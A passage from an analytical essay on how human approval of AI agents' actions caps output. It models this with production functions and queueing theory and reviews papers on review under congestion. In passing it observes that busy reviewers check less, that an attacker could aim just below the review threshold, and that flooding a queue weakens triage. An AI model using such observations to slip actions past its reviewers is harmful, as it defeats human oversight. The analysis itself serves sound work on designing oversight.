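Chaining can also lead a firm to give AI a step that people do better. In one of the paper's examples (taking its time units as minutes), AI succeeds at the middle of three steps only 30 percent of the time, and a worker could do that step by hand in 6 minutes. If the firm decides on each step separately, using AI only where it saves human time, the three steps take 35.4 minutes of human time. Chaining all three takes 15.6 minutes, because the first step is slow to do by hand and slow to check, and in a chain the worker does neither.

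The order of the steps matters for the same reason. In another example, AI does two steps badly and two fairly well. If the two kinds alternate, the firm uses no AI and needs 28 minutes of labour. If the two steps that AI does fairly well are adjacent, the firm can chain them and needs about 24 minutes. Better models may therefore change little until they make a new chain worthwhile. In a two-step case, labour falls from 14 minutes to about 10 as AI quality rises from 0.5 to 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. The firm then chains the steps, and labour falls to 4 minutes as quality reaches 1.

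### Missed failures and slower checks

These savings depend on workers noticing every failed chain. If they instead catch 80 percent of failures, 5.1 percent of finished five-step tasks contain a faulty step when workers check each step, and 5.5 percent do when they check only the end of the chain. The difference is small because the catch rate is assumed to be the same in both cases. This assumption favors checking only at the end, since a wrong figure that the AI fetched in the second step may be impossible to detect in a well-written report.

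If checking the end of the chain catches only half of the failures, 12.8 percent of finished tasks are faulty. Measured review time falls from 2.6 minutes per task to 2.3, because reviewers don't send back the failures they miss. Four reviewers would finish about 106 tasks an hour this way, compared with 23 if they checked each step and caught 80 percent of failures. But faulty tasks would rise from about one an hour to almost 14.

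In the chain with the 30 percent step, almost three in four attempts fail, so even if the worker caught 80 percent of the failures, 37 percent of the results the worker accepts would be faulty.

Starting again also has to be harmless. An agent can redraft a report many times, but it can't take back a payment it made during a failed attempt. A company that requires approval for payments has to end the chain at the payment, however reliable the agent is.

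The other doubtful assumption is that a long chain is as quick to check as a short one. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the check could take longer for each step it covers, and say that chaining would still be worthwhile as long as this extra time is less than the step would take on its own. If each additional step in the example adds half a minute to the 2-minute check, the best chain has 6 steps instead of about 20, and review takes 61 seconds per step instead of 17. The limit with unlimited compute drops from 860 steps an hour to 235.

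If each additional step adds the full 2 minutes of review, the strict model applies again. Chaining then saves no review time and causes more reruns. The gain from chaining therefore depends on whether the last output contains enough evidence to judge the earlier steps. Code that passes good tests may contain that evidence, but a recommendation based on fifty documents probably doesn't, unless the reviewer opens some of them.

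### Chains in occupations and business processes

Demirer and colleagues looked for chains in two datasets. One was O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks. The other was a catalogue of business processes from the American Productivity & Quality Center, which lists activities in the order practitioners perform them. O\*NET gives no order, so they had a language model put each occupation's tasks in order. They used Anthropic's classification of millions of conversations with Claude to identify the tasks that AI performs.

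Runs of consecutive AI tasks averaged 1.45 tasks in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes. Both averages are higher than what the researchers got by shuffling the tasks 1,000 times, but most of these "chains" are single tasks. In comparisons within occupation groups or within types of activity, AI was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to perform a task if it performed the one immediately before or after. Whether AI performed a task two places away made no clear difference.

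Finally, they tested whether AI performs less of the work when the steps that suit it are scattered. In the business processes, an increase of one standard deviation in scatter was associated with a fall of 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations in the share of steps that AI performed. They found no clear effect across occupations. They attribute the difference to the better record of task order in the business processes, although that dataset covers less of the economy and its AI labels come from loosely matched O\*NET tasks.

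The researchers describe these results as associations, not causal effects. The data also don't record who checked what, which is a more basic limitation for studying review time. Someone who checks two neighbouring AI tasks separately leaves the same record as someone who checks only the second. The results suggest that AI tasks cluster, as the model predicts, but not that clustering saves people review time.

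### Ceilings without strict fixed proportions

Chaining makes review per action, h, variable, but output still has a ceiling. The same is true of any CES function with an elasticity below one, because ρ is then negative. Compute allows X = K/k actions, and review allows R = H/h. As compute grows, X^ρ shrinks to zero and output approaches (1−a)^(1/ρ) × R, where 1−a is the weight on review. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, this limit is 2R.

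Output can exceed H/h here because h is only the review time at the starting mix, where X equals R. As compute grows, each action gets less review, but at an elasticity of 0.5 it never gets less than half the original amount. With an elasticity of one, review per action can fall towards zero and output has no limit. Output has a ceiling whenever each action needs a minimum amount of review that compute can't replace. That minimum is h in the strict model and 17 seconds in the chaining example.

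A ceiling may still be too high to matter. The table shows output as a multiple of R, with equal weights and compute starting at X = R.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output after compute rises 100-fold | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (Leontief) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.33 | 16 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 10 | none |

At an elasticity of 0.5, nine times the original compute brings output to 90 percent of its ceiling. At 0.8, that takes about two million times as much. A company with an elasticity of 0.8 would notice diminishing returns for years and never come near the ceiling, so an estimate that the elasticity is "below one" is of little use unless we know how far below.

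### Verification as the binding constraint

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu call human verification the binding constraint on growth. They write that the value agents produce remains "strictly capped by society's verification bandwidth". Their production equations contain no such cap, because they combine two kinds of labour in Cobb–Douglas form:

effective labour = (non-measurable capacity)^(1−α) × (measurable capacity)^α

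Non-measurable capacity is the time people spend steering and verifying, multiplied by their experience. Measurable capacity is the time people spend on work that metrics can capture, plus the agent labour that counts as verified. Catalini, Hui and Wu chose this functional form because it is simple and makes human verification more valuable as agents become abundant. Verification does become more valuable in the model, but it doesn't put a ceiling on effective labour. Each doubling of measurable capacity raises effective labour by the same percentage, however scarce verification has become.

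Agent labour adds to measurable capacity in proportion to the *verifiable share*, which is the share of tasks for which an agent costs less than a human worker and verifying the result costs less than the most that anyone would pay for it. Suppose there are ten equally large kinds of task. Eight meet the first condition, six meet the second, and five meet both. The verifiable share is then 0.5, so 1,000 units of agent labour add 500 to measurable capacity.

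More compute makes agents cheaper at more tasks, which can raise the share to at most 0.6 in this example. The amount of agent labour keeps growing, however, and at a share of 0.6, two million units count as 1.2 million. The share therefore limits which tasks agents can usefully do, but not how many times they can do them. Catalini, Hui and Wu note that judging a hundred agents at once is a throughput problem even for someone who could judge one, but none of their equations has those agents competing for the same person's hours.

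Catalini, Hui and Wu's cost of verification also differs from h. It equals the verifier's wage times the delay before the result becomes known, divided by the verifier's experience. The delay is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment. They count the delay as time during which someone is liable for an undetected error, whether or not anyone is working. So a contract that takes ten minutes to read may be very expensive to verify, and the verifiable share can't be converted into reviewer minutes.

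Other parts of the model do limit agents. People gain experience by doing routine work or practising in simulations, so if agents take over the routine work and nobody pays for practice, experience decays and the verifiable share shrinks. Unverified agents also waste resources, in proportion to their number and to how far they depart from what people want. The model ties agent labour to the capital stock, so this waste acts like faster depreciation and, for given knowledge and experience, lowers the level at which capital stops growing.

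The only explicit cap on agents is a policy that Catalini, Hui and Wu recommend. It limits the total loss from unverified agents to a risk budget X̄:

agent labour ≤ X̄ / [(1 − alignment) × (1 − verifiable share)]

Alignment runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely agents follow human intentions. With alignment at 0.9 and a verifiable share of 0.6, the cap is 25 times the risk budget. Raising alignment to 0.95 doubles the cap without any more review time. The cap is therefore a limit on risk that someone has to enforce. The model could produce the cap on output that the paper describes if the Cobb–Douglas form were replaced with a CES function whose elasticity is below one, or if the volume of verified work times the review time per item had to fit within the hours available.

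### Many producers with fixed proportions

The economist Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1955 that Cobb–Douglas can still describe a whole economy in which every producer has fixed proportions. In his model, each producer has a limited capacity and its own fixed proportions of inputs, and operates only if the value of its output covers the cost of its inputs. When an input becomes cheaper, no producer changes its proportions, but producers that use a lot of that input start operating, so the economy's overall input mix changes.

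Suppose that firms' capacity is spread evenly over all combinations of compute per action and review per action. An action is worth $1, a unit of compute costs p, and a unit of review costs r. A firm operates if its inputs cost at most $1 per action. Adding up the firms that operate, total output is proportional to 1/(pr), total compute to 1/(p²r) and total review to 1/(pr²), which gives

total output = constant × (total compute × total review)^(1/3)

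This is a Cobb–Douglas function. Doubling compute while total review stays the same always raises output by 26 percent, although each firm on its own would hit a ceiling. Other spreads of capacity give other exponents, provided they follow a power law, as the Pareto distribution does.

The result depends on some firms using almost no review. As compute becomes abundant and review scarce, production shifts to those firms, and the even spread always includes some that need even less. *Inverse problems in models of resource distribution* (2017) calls this property a "horn of plenty" and treats it as a reason to be critical of the Cobb–Douglas function. If every action needs at least ten seconds of review, output has a ceiling again. The Cobb–Douglas form therefore suits an economy where some agents need almost no approval better than one where the law requires approval for every action.

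*Differences and Connections Between Individual (Leontief Type) Activities and Aggregate (Cobb-Douglas Type)* (2025) also aims to describe an economy of Leontief producers with a Cobb–Douglas or CES function. Demirer and colleagues use Houthakker's approach to get a CES function from their firms, which all choose the same chains and job design and then discover how effectively they can use AI. When the labour that checks AI becomes cheaper, firms that use AI less effectively can also afford to produce. Demirer and colleagues derive the distribution of firms for which total output follows a CES function with an elasticity below one.

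In that derivation, they assume that the elasticity is below one but don't show it, and any value below one would work. The inputs are checking labour, manual labour and capital, with no separate input for compute. They note that the function holds only along a narrow path of input combinations, because every firm uses the same amount of manual labour per unit. The derivation therefore doesn't estimate how easily compute replaces review.

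Houthakker's result makes it harder to test the ceiling by comparing firms. A researcher might find that compute and review substitute easily across an industry even though every team in it uses them in fixed proportions. A better test would add compute to a team whose reviewers and approval rules stay the same.

### Output that falls as AI use grows

So far extra compute has been useless at worst. Montes de Oca (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Human Headcount and Stochastic AI Resource Capacity*, models a software company in which it can do harm, because engineers have to review what AI produces. The company has N engineers, each of whom uses T tokens a month (tokens are the units of text that models process and vendors charge for). Output is

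output = A × N^(α+β) × T^β × e^(−λT)

The term T^β represents the gain from using more AI, and e^(−λT) represents the loss as reviewing overloads the engineers. A stands for the quality of the company's code and tools. At a fixed headcount, output rises until T reaches β/λ and then falls. With β at 0.4 and λ at 0.008 per million tokens, output peaks at 50 million tokens per engineer per month. It is 93 percent of the peak at 25 million tokens, 88 percent at 100 million, and 52 percent at 200 million.

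In the paper's examples α and β add up to one, so peak output is proportional to the number of engineers, just as the strict ceiling H/h is proportional to reviewer time. A manager who can limit token use would stop at 50 million, where output peaks. The decline beyond that point matters only if engineers have to deal with everything the agents produce, or if nobody knows where the peak is.

The evidence for a decline is thin. Montes de Oca builds it into the formula and supports it with an experiment in which consultants who used AI on a task beyond its abilities were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct. That experiment tested the use of AI on an unsuitable task, not the effect of having too much output to review. Montes de Oca bases the position of the peak on reports of heavy but productive use, at around 50 to 100 million tokens a month, and so assumes a peak near the top of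 current use instead of finding one. Montes de Oca calls the parameters illustrative and says that estimating them would require records of the same users over time.

The paper's main question is how to divide a fixed budget between engineers and tokens when token bills are unpredictable. At the same budget, a team of 50 can afford too few tokens per engineer, while a team of 24 can afford so many that it passes the peak, though only because the model assumes it spends its whole budget. When bills are less predictable, the company should have fewer engineers with more tokens each, because every engineer adds to the reserve it must hold against overruns. If swings in the bill grow with planned use, the effect reverses and the company should cut tokens per engineer.

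Montes de Oca cites typical spending of $150 to $250 per developer a month, or 1 to 2 percent of the cost of employing one, and concludes that the best level of use is then close to the peak. In this model, engineers' capacity to review therefore limits most companies more than the cost of tokens does.

All the engineers in the model are identical, and overload depends only on tokens per engineer. Montes de Oca notes that this rules out dedicated reviewers and pooled review queues. The model therefore gives the same result whether two engineers each review their own agents' work or share one queue, even though sharing would let one help when the other has a backlog.

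## Queueing theory: one pool of reviewers shared by many agents

The formula min(K/k, H/h) adds up reviewers' minutes but does not account for when requests arrive. When many agents share a few reviewers, five requests may come in at once and then none for ten minutes. According to queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, the ceiling on output is still H/h if the average review takes the same time however busy the reviewers are. However, requests have to wait, and output falls somewhat short of the ceiling when agents and reviewers are closely matched. The fixed ratio fails only if review time changes with the load.

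### Agents that stop while they wait

Suppose one reviewer serves N agents. Each agent works for 18 minutes on average, requests approval and stops until it gets an answer. A review takes 2 minutes on average. An agent therefore needs at least 20 minutes per request, and the reviewer can answer at most one request every 2 minutes:

approvals per minute ≤ min(N/20, 1/2)

This is a Leontief function of agents and reviewers, with its corner at 10 agents. If every agent works for exactly 18 minutes and every review takes exactly 2, ten agents reach the full 30 approvals an hour, even if they all make their first request at the same moment. The reviewer answers those requests 2 minutes apart, so the next requests also come 2 minutes apart, and no agent waits again.

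Real times vary. Suppose that working times and review times both follow an exponential distribution, which has many short times and a few long ones. Let pₙ be the probability that n agents are stopped, either waiting or under review. Each of the other N − n agents makes requests at a rate of 1/18 a minute, and the reviewer finishes reviews at a rate of 1/2 a minute. In the long run, the number of stopped agents rises from n to n + 1 as often as it falls back, so

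pₙ × (N − n)/18 = pₙ₊₁ × 1/2

Each probability is therefore (N − n)/9 times the one before, and together they add up to one. With ten agents, p₀ is 0.168, so the reviewer is idle 16.8 percent of the time and completes 0.832/2 = 0.416 reviews a minute, or 25 an hour. Each agent gets an answer every 10/0.416 = 24 minutes. It works for 18 of those minutes and spends the other 6 waiting or under review.

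| Agents | Upper limit per hour | Approvals per hour | Minutes from request to answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 15 | 14.3 | 3 |
| 10 | 30 | 25.0 | 6 |
| 15 | 30 | 29.4 | 13 |
| 20 | 30 | 29.98 | 22 |
| 40 | 30 | 30.0 | 62 |

With random timing, output levels off gradually rather than at a sharp corner. Going from 10 agents to 20 raises output by a fifth, whereas the strict fixed-proportions function predicts no gain. Someone with data only on teams of 5 to 15 agents might conclude that agents can partly replace reviewer time, even though the average review takes 2 minutes throughout. Beyond about 15 agents, an extra agent adds almost no output and mainly increases waiting. The queue can't grow without limit, however, because an agent waiting for review makes no further requests.

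### Fan-out

Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can operate effectively *fan-out*. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define it as

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction effort) / interaction effort

Neglect time is how long a robot performs acceptably without attention, and interaction effort is roughly the time a person needs to get it going again. With a neglect time of 18 minutes and an interaction effort of 2 minutes, fan-out is 10, which is the corner in the example. Olsen and Goodrich also describe the flat part of the function. Performance rises as a person takes on more robots, until the person is overloaded and another robot doesn't improve it.

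Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that this formula is too optimistic because it leaves out waiting. They add the waiting time to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Twelve people each supervised four simulated drones on bombing missions, using one of four versions of a planning display. On average, an interaction with a drone took 82 seconds, and a drone waited 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another one and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed it needed attention. In the busier sessions, including these waits lowered the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the display. The experiment didn't test these predictions, because it never changed the number of drones. Only three people used each display.

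The formula is also a poor guide to the approval ceiling, because a reviewer can answer one agent while another waits. With ten agents in the example, the average wait before review is 4 minutes, and the formula gives 18/(2 + 4) + 1 = 4 agents. Four agents would get fewer than 12 approvals an hour, while ten get 25. The lower number of agents makes sense for drones that may fly into danger while they wait, but an agent that has stopped before a gated action usually loses only time.

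Waits that the operator doesn't notice are more relevant. They made up 63 to 72 percent of all waiting in the experiment, and they reduce throughput because the operator is doing nothing in the meantime. An approval prompt should make them rarer by showing the reviewer that the agent has stopped, but it can't help if the reviewer is looking at another screen.

The number of agents one person can manage also depends on trust. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) distinguishes how long a robot can work by itself from how long the operator thinks it can. In its experiment, people managed fewer robots than the two most common fan-out models predicted. The paper's own model predicts that this gap grows as operators' estimates get further from the robots' real ability. Similarly, a reviewer who keeps checking agents that haven't asked for anything uses up review capacity.

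### The cost of switching between agents

A reviewer who turns to a different agent has to work out what it is doing before judging its request. Olsen and Goodrich call this context acquisition. They expect it to take longer with more robots, and think it is probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots become.

If every request needs an extra half minute of this kind, a review takes 2.5 minutes and the ceiling drops from 30 an hour to 24. This is still a fixed ratio. But if the extra time is 3 seconds for each agent the reviewer is responsible for, a review takes 2.5 minutes with 10 agents, 3 minutes with 20, and 4 minutes with 40. The ceiling falls from 24 an hour to 20 and then to 15, so adding agents reduces output. Cummings and Mitchell couldn't separate switching time from the rest of the interaction in their data, and the better evidence comes from field studies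 of people who handle several cases at once.

Reviewers can save switching time by taking several requests from one agent together. Three requests would need half a minute to take in the context and 6 minutes of review, or 2.17 minutes each, which raises the ceiling from 24 to almost 28 requests an hour. This works only if the agent can do something else while its requests wait, because an agent that stops at every request never has more than one waiting.

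### Requests that arrive regardless

An agent that carries on with other work while it waits for review keeps sending requests at the same rate when the reviewer is busy. If ten agents each make a request every 18 minutes, whether or not they have had an answer, they send 33 an hour to a reviewer who can handle 30, and the queue grows for as long as they run. The same kind of queue forms when the requests come from many customers' agents, which the reviewers' employer can't pause.

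Below the ceiling, the wait depends on *utilisation*, the share of the reviewer's time that requests take up. Write ρ for utilisation, λ for the rate at which requests arrive and W for the average wait before review, and suppose that requests arrive independently at random. A new request finds λW others waiting on average, and reviewing them takes ρW minutes. It also has to wait for the review in progress, if there is one. This adds λE[S²]/2 on average, where E[S²] is the average of the squared review time. The square appears because a long review is more likely to be under way when a request arrives, and also leaves more time to wait. So W = ρW + λE[S²]/2, which gives

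W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average review time

In this equation, known as the *Pollaczek–Khinchine formula*, c² is the variance of review times divided by the square of their average. If review times are exponentially distributed, c² is one, so at 95 percent utilisation a request waits 19 × 2 = 38 minutes on average when reviews average 2 minutes. If every review took exactly 2 minutes, c² would be zero and the average wait would be 19 minutes.

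In the earlier example with several kinds of action, 20 percent of actions took 6 minutes to review and the rest took 1. Reviews in that mix also average 2 minutes with a c² of one, so requests would again wait 38 minutes. If software approved the routine actions, the reviewer would be busy 57 percent of the time and the risky ones would wait only 4 minutes. Most of the gain comes from lower utilisation, and some comes from the remaining reviews all taking the same time.

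### Sharing one queue

Suppose four reviewers each have their own agents and queue, and each is busy 95 percent of the time. Together they receive 114 requests an hour, and a request waits 38 minutes on average. If they instead share one queue, the average wait falls to 9 minutes, because no reviewer is idle while a colleague has a backlog.

The wait in a shared queue with c reviewers is

W = P/(cμ − λ)

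where μ is the rate at which one reviewer works and P is the probability that all of them are busy. The Erlang C formula gives P. With a = λ/μ and A = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a),

P = A / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c−1)! + A)

In the example, the reviewers can handle cμ = 2 requests a minute, λ is 1.9 and P is 0.89, so W is 0.89/0.1 = 8.9 minutes.

| Utilisation | Requests per hour, four reviewers | Wait with separate queues (minutes) | Wait with one shared queue (minutes) |
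| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 84 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| 90% | 108 | 18 | 3.9 |
| 95% | 114 | 38 | 8.9 |
| 99% | 119 | 198 | 49 |

Four reviewers can handle at most 120 requests an hour, whether they work separately or share a queue. A company that needs quick answers has to accept fewer. If the average wait can be no longer than one minute, four separate reviewers can accept only 40 requests an hour in total, while four who share a queue can accept about 90.

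Engineers plan for such slack. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), which uses the Erlang C formula for repair robots in space, recommends a planning limit of 60 to 70 percent utilisation until a detailed simulation is available. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people performed significantly worse above 70 percent utilisation. At 70 percent, the four reviewers would take 84 requests an hour.

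Pooling reviewers helps less when agents stop working while they wait for review. Two reviewers who each handle ten agents complete 50 reviews an hour in total, compared with 53 if they share all twenty. Pooling can also make delays worse if reviewers are slower with agents they don't know. At 114 requests an hour, if review time rose by just over 5 percent, requests would arrive faster than the two reviewers could handle them.

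### Simultaneous requests

The formulas above assume that agents make requests independently. Requests often won't be independent, because one broken service or ambiguous instruction can stop many agents at once, as when a power cut in San Francisco left robotaxis waiting for remote help.

If the lone reviewer still gets 28.5 requests an hour, but in groups of five, each group is effectively one job averaging 10 minutes. Its c² is only 0.2, since long and short reviews partly cancel out within a group. The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula then gives a wait of 19 × 0.6 × 10 = 114 minutes before the reviewer starts on a group. The average request waits another 4 minutes for others in its group, so the total is 118 minutes instead of 38. Utilisation and the ceiling do not change.

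Pooling reviewers helps less when the same fault stops many agents at once. Four reviewers who share one queue can help each other when one of them happens to get more work than usual, but not when the fault stops all their agents.

### Which question to answer first

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies agents that lack a piece of information and share one person who might supply it. In the paper's example, one coding agent needs to know which time zone defines a business day, and another needs to know whether customers may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. In the model, an agent can search its records for the answer, ask the person, or do work that doesn't depend on the answer. It can keep searching after it asks, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

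An agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, since it loses nothing while it waits, but asking early increases the demand on the person. Wang and colleagues also prove that no ranking that scores each agent separately always gives the best order. Suppose, for example, that the person answers one question per hour. Agent A costs $3 for each hour its task is unfinished and can do nothing until it gets an answer. Agent B costs $4 an hour but has two hours of other work. The person should answer A first, because B is busy for two hours anyway. The total cost is then $3 + $8 = $11, compared with $14 in the opposite order. Now add agent C, which costs $10 an hour and has no other work. C should come first, and B should now come before A, for a total of $27 instead of $28. The order of A and B reverses, although neither has changed, because B would run out of other work if it came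 last.

Wang and colleagues propose a policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its cost was on average within 0.07 percent of the best possible, and 18 to 31 percent below that of three standard rules for when to ask. The model assumes that every answer is correct and takes one period, so it excludes the possibility that a longer queue makes the person careless.

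Missing information also differs from missing approval because an agent can sometimes find the information itself. If it finds the time zone in old records, for example, it replaces human time with compute. An agent can't get approval by searching, so for actions that require approval, only the choice of order and the use of waiting time still apply.

Robots in *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) can decide not to join the operator's queue. Each compares the benefit of help with what it would lose by waiting, which keeps the queue from growing indefinitely. A robot that doesn't join tries to manage alone and may fail. An AI agent that didn't queue for review of a gated action would have to give up the action or find another way to do the task.

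### Rework and longer queues

So far, a review has ended the reviewer's involvement. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that has to repair the errors it misses. The team either does a task by hand or reviews an AI draft, which costs no human time to produce. If a reviewer spends r hours on a draft, the probability that an error remains undetected is

p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)e^(−κr)

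Without review it is p₀, and no amount of review brings it below p∞. The reviewer's skill, κ, determines how fast it falls in between, and each further minute achieves less than the one before. An undetected error returns to the same team as rework. If R is the time the rework takes, and M is one when an error escapes and zero otherwise, the total human time is

T = r + M × R

The average review time per action, h, therefore becomes r + p(r) × (average rework), so faster review can lower the ceiling. Suppose that 20 percent of an agent's actions are faulty, thorough review could find every fault (p∞ = 0), κ is 1 per minute, and repairing a missed fault takes 30 minutes. With 2 minutes of review, the average action takes 2.8 minutes of human time. With 1 minute of review, it takes 3.2 minutes, so the reviewer handles 19 actions an hour instead of 21. The reviewer would save time only if somebody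 else did the repairs. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that AI looks artificially cheap when its errors fall on customers or other teams.

Rework also makes the time per task less predictable, which lengthens the queue through c². Write τ for the average human time per task, with H for work by hand and A for AI-assisted work. From the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, Bartolucci and Vivo derive that AI shortens waits if and only if

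(1 + c²_A)/(1 + c²_H) < (τ_H/τ_A)² × (1 − ρ_A)/(1 − ρ_H)

The left side measures how much more unpredictable AI makes the work. The right side grows with the time AI saves and with how close the team was to overload without AI.

In their illustration, a task takes 1 hour by hand, with a c² of 0.10. With AI, a reviewer spends half an hour on each draft, and 15 percent of drafts come back as rework. This lowers the average human time per task to 0.85 hours but raises c² to 1.25. If 0.5 tasks arrive per hour, the wait is 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI. If 0.9 tasks arrive per hour, the wait is almost 5 hours by hand and just over 3 with AI. The waits are equal at 0.76 tasks per hour.

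This affects waiting, while the ceiling depends only on the average. By hand the team can finish one task an hour, and with AI about 1.18. If 1.1 tasks arrive per hour, the queue is stable only if AI handles more than a certain share of them. With C for the human hours available per hour, that share is

(λτ_H − C) / (λ(τ_H − τ_A))

or 61 percent here. Above 1.18 tasks an hour, no share is enough. The fixed-proportions ceiling survives rework as long as h includes the repairs.

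### Why busy reviewers check less

Bartolucci and Vivo then let reviewers choose how long to spend on each draft. After a quick look, the reviewer estimates the probability π that the draft contains an error. An error that escapes costs K, and an hour of review costs θ because other tasks have to wait. For this part they assume that enough review could catch every error. The reviewer minimises

θr + Kπe^(−κr)

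The best policy is to pass any draft whose risk is below θ/(κK) without review. Riskier drafts get

r = (1/κ) × ln(κKπ/θ)

Bartolucci and Vivo calculate θ from the queue, as the extra waiting cost from spending slightly more human time per task. When the queue is longer, θ is higher, so more drafts go through unchecked and the rest get less time. Review time also affects the queue, so the problem is circular and can have more than one solution. They use the least congested one.

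They compare two situations with the same number of drafts per hour. In the first, most drafts are of moderate risk, the team is busy 50 percent of the time, and reviewers skip drafts with less than an 11 percent chance of an error. In the second, more drafts are risky, the team is busy 62 percent of the time, and reviewers skip drafts with less than a 33 percent chance of an error. Under their formula, a draft with a 40 percent chance of an error gets 40 minutes of review in the first situation and 6 minutes in the second.

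Substituting the best r back into the error formula gives every reviewed draft the same risk of error after review, θ/(κK), which is also the threshold for skipping review. That risk is 33 percent in the busier situation, up from 11 percent before, so no review there would meet a company standard of 11 percent.

Review time per action now depends on the load, so the fixed ratio no longer holds. Approved throughput can rise well above H/h, the limit in the fixed-proportions model, while safe throughput falls. This decline is gradual, unlike the sudden collapse that Romanchuk and Bondar claim. It can happen even if reviewers are not lazy or tired, because a reviewer who correctly weighs errors against delays would also review faster as the load grows.

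Whether the behaviour is right for the organisation depends on K and θ. Reviewers who are blamed for delays but not errors will use too low a K. Delay costs less when agents can wait overnight, so θ is lower. At the ceiling, though, a reviewer minute remains expensive even if waiting costs nothing, because a longer review displaces another action. That minute was worth $5 in the earlier worked example. If a law or contract fixes the standard of review, reviewers can't make this trade, and the ceiling applies again.

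Bartolucci and Vivo derive these results from assumed numbers, not from records of real reviewers. They consider it plausible that θ rises with the load, though they say it need not always do so. Their model treats errors as accidents, but they note that an attacker who learned which drafts get little review could aim just below the threshold, and they suggest making some checks random.

### Sending people less as the queue grows

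An organisation can also leave the reviews alone and change how many cases reach the reviewers. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model a system that gives each task a risk score s and either handles it automatically or sends it to a person. It should send the task to a person if

expected cost of automating ≥ fee for the review + V(q + 1) − V(q)

V(q) is the expected future cost when q tasks are waiting or under review, so the last two terms are the shadow price of a place in the queue. Wang and Rachev prove that this price rises with the backlog, and so does the minimum risk score for sending a task to human review.

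In the simulation, automating a task with score s costs 50s² on average, and the review fee is 2. If a place in the queue costs nothing, the system sends every task scoring at least 0.2 to a person, which is 66 percent of tasks. If a place costs 6, the threshold rises to 0.4 and the share falls to 23 percent.

The model can also become less reliable for a while. In the simulation, this doubles the cost of automating, which lowers the bar from 0.4 to 0.28 if the queue price stays the same. But an unreliable model also sends people more work, which raises the queue price and pushes the bar back up. Wang and Rachev's proof that the bar falls overall assumes that the first effect is larger.

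They compared three policies with 10 tasks arriving per minute and five reviewers who each handle 1.2 a minute.

| Policy | Average cost | Average tasks waiting or under review | Severe errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed bar | 58.4 | 0.22 | 40.9% |
| Bar depends on backlog | 27.0 | 5.78 | 4.7% |
| Bar depends on backlog and reliability | 26.1 | 6.14 | 2.5% |

Wang and Rachev emphasise the 55 percent saving compared with the fixed bar. That comparison is weak because the five reviewers had an average of only 0.22 tasks among them, so they were idle more than 95 percent of the time. A lower fixed bar would presumably have used them better. Comparing the other two policies is more informative. The policy that also reacted to the model's reliability nearly halved severe errors relative to the other, but reduced total cost by less than 4 percent.

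The design gives up accuracy on medium-risk tasks, because the system handles them automatically when reviewers are busy instead of sending them for review. It also assumes that reviewers are always correct and work at the same speed. A person or a faulty group of agents that can flood the queue can raise the level of risk at which the system sends other tasks to a reviewer.

The ceiling reappears once someone sets a limit on how much risk may go unreviewed. Wang and Rachev prove that if, on average over good and bad periods, tasks above this limit arrive faster than people can review them, every policy either breaks the limit or lets the queue grow forever. The four reviewers can together handle 120 actions an hour, so agents can take 1,200 actions an hour if a tenth need review. If the model becomes less reliable and a fifth need review, agents can take only 600. The Leontief function therefore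 applies to the actions that need review, and total output depends on what share of all actions they make up.

Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, use a method with a statistical guarantee to decide which cases to refer to a person. For each case, such as a card payment that may be fraudulent, the method produces a set of possible labels. With an error allowance α of 0.10, the set contains the true label at least 90 percent of the time, for fraudulent and legitimate payments separately. The system acts on the label if the set contains exactly one, and refers the case to a person if it contains both or neither.

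Across 15 datasets, the basic version of this method referred 38 percent of cases to people, and a version tuned to reduce costs referred 72 percent. If each review takes 2 minutes, 1,000 cases an hour would need at least 13 reviewers with the basic version and 24 with the tuned one. Singh and colleagues propose raising α when there are too few reviewers. This shrinks the sets, so more of them contain a single label and fewer cases go to people.

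This weakens the guarantee, because with α at 0.20 the sets may miss the true label for a fifth of fraudulent payments instead of a tenth. Raising α too far can also increase referrals again, because some sets become empty and the method refers those cases too. A team with enough reviewers for 12 percent of cases might therefore find no α that brings referrals that low.

Singh and colleagues kept α at 0.10 in all their experiments and didn't simulate a queue, so the adjustment remains a proposal. Their cost model also assumes that reviewers' error rate stays constant, although they warn that a high volume of referrals would tire reviewers and increase their errors.

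Both designs protect the time each review gets by letting more cases through unreviewed. They therefore suit fraud screening or content moderation better than gated actions, which can't proceed without approval. A company could apply them to agents only by deciding in advance that some actions can skip approval when reviewers are busy. Otherwise the agents have to wait.

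## Experiments on people who approve agents' actions

Queueing theory predicts that reviewers check less as congestion grows, but it has to assume how many harmful actions they catch. Experimenters can measure that number by planting a harmful action among harmless ones and recording whether the reviewer stops it.

### One dangerous command per session

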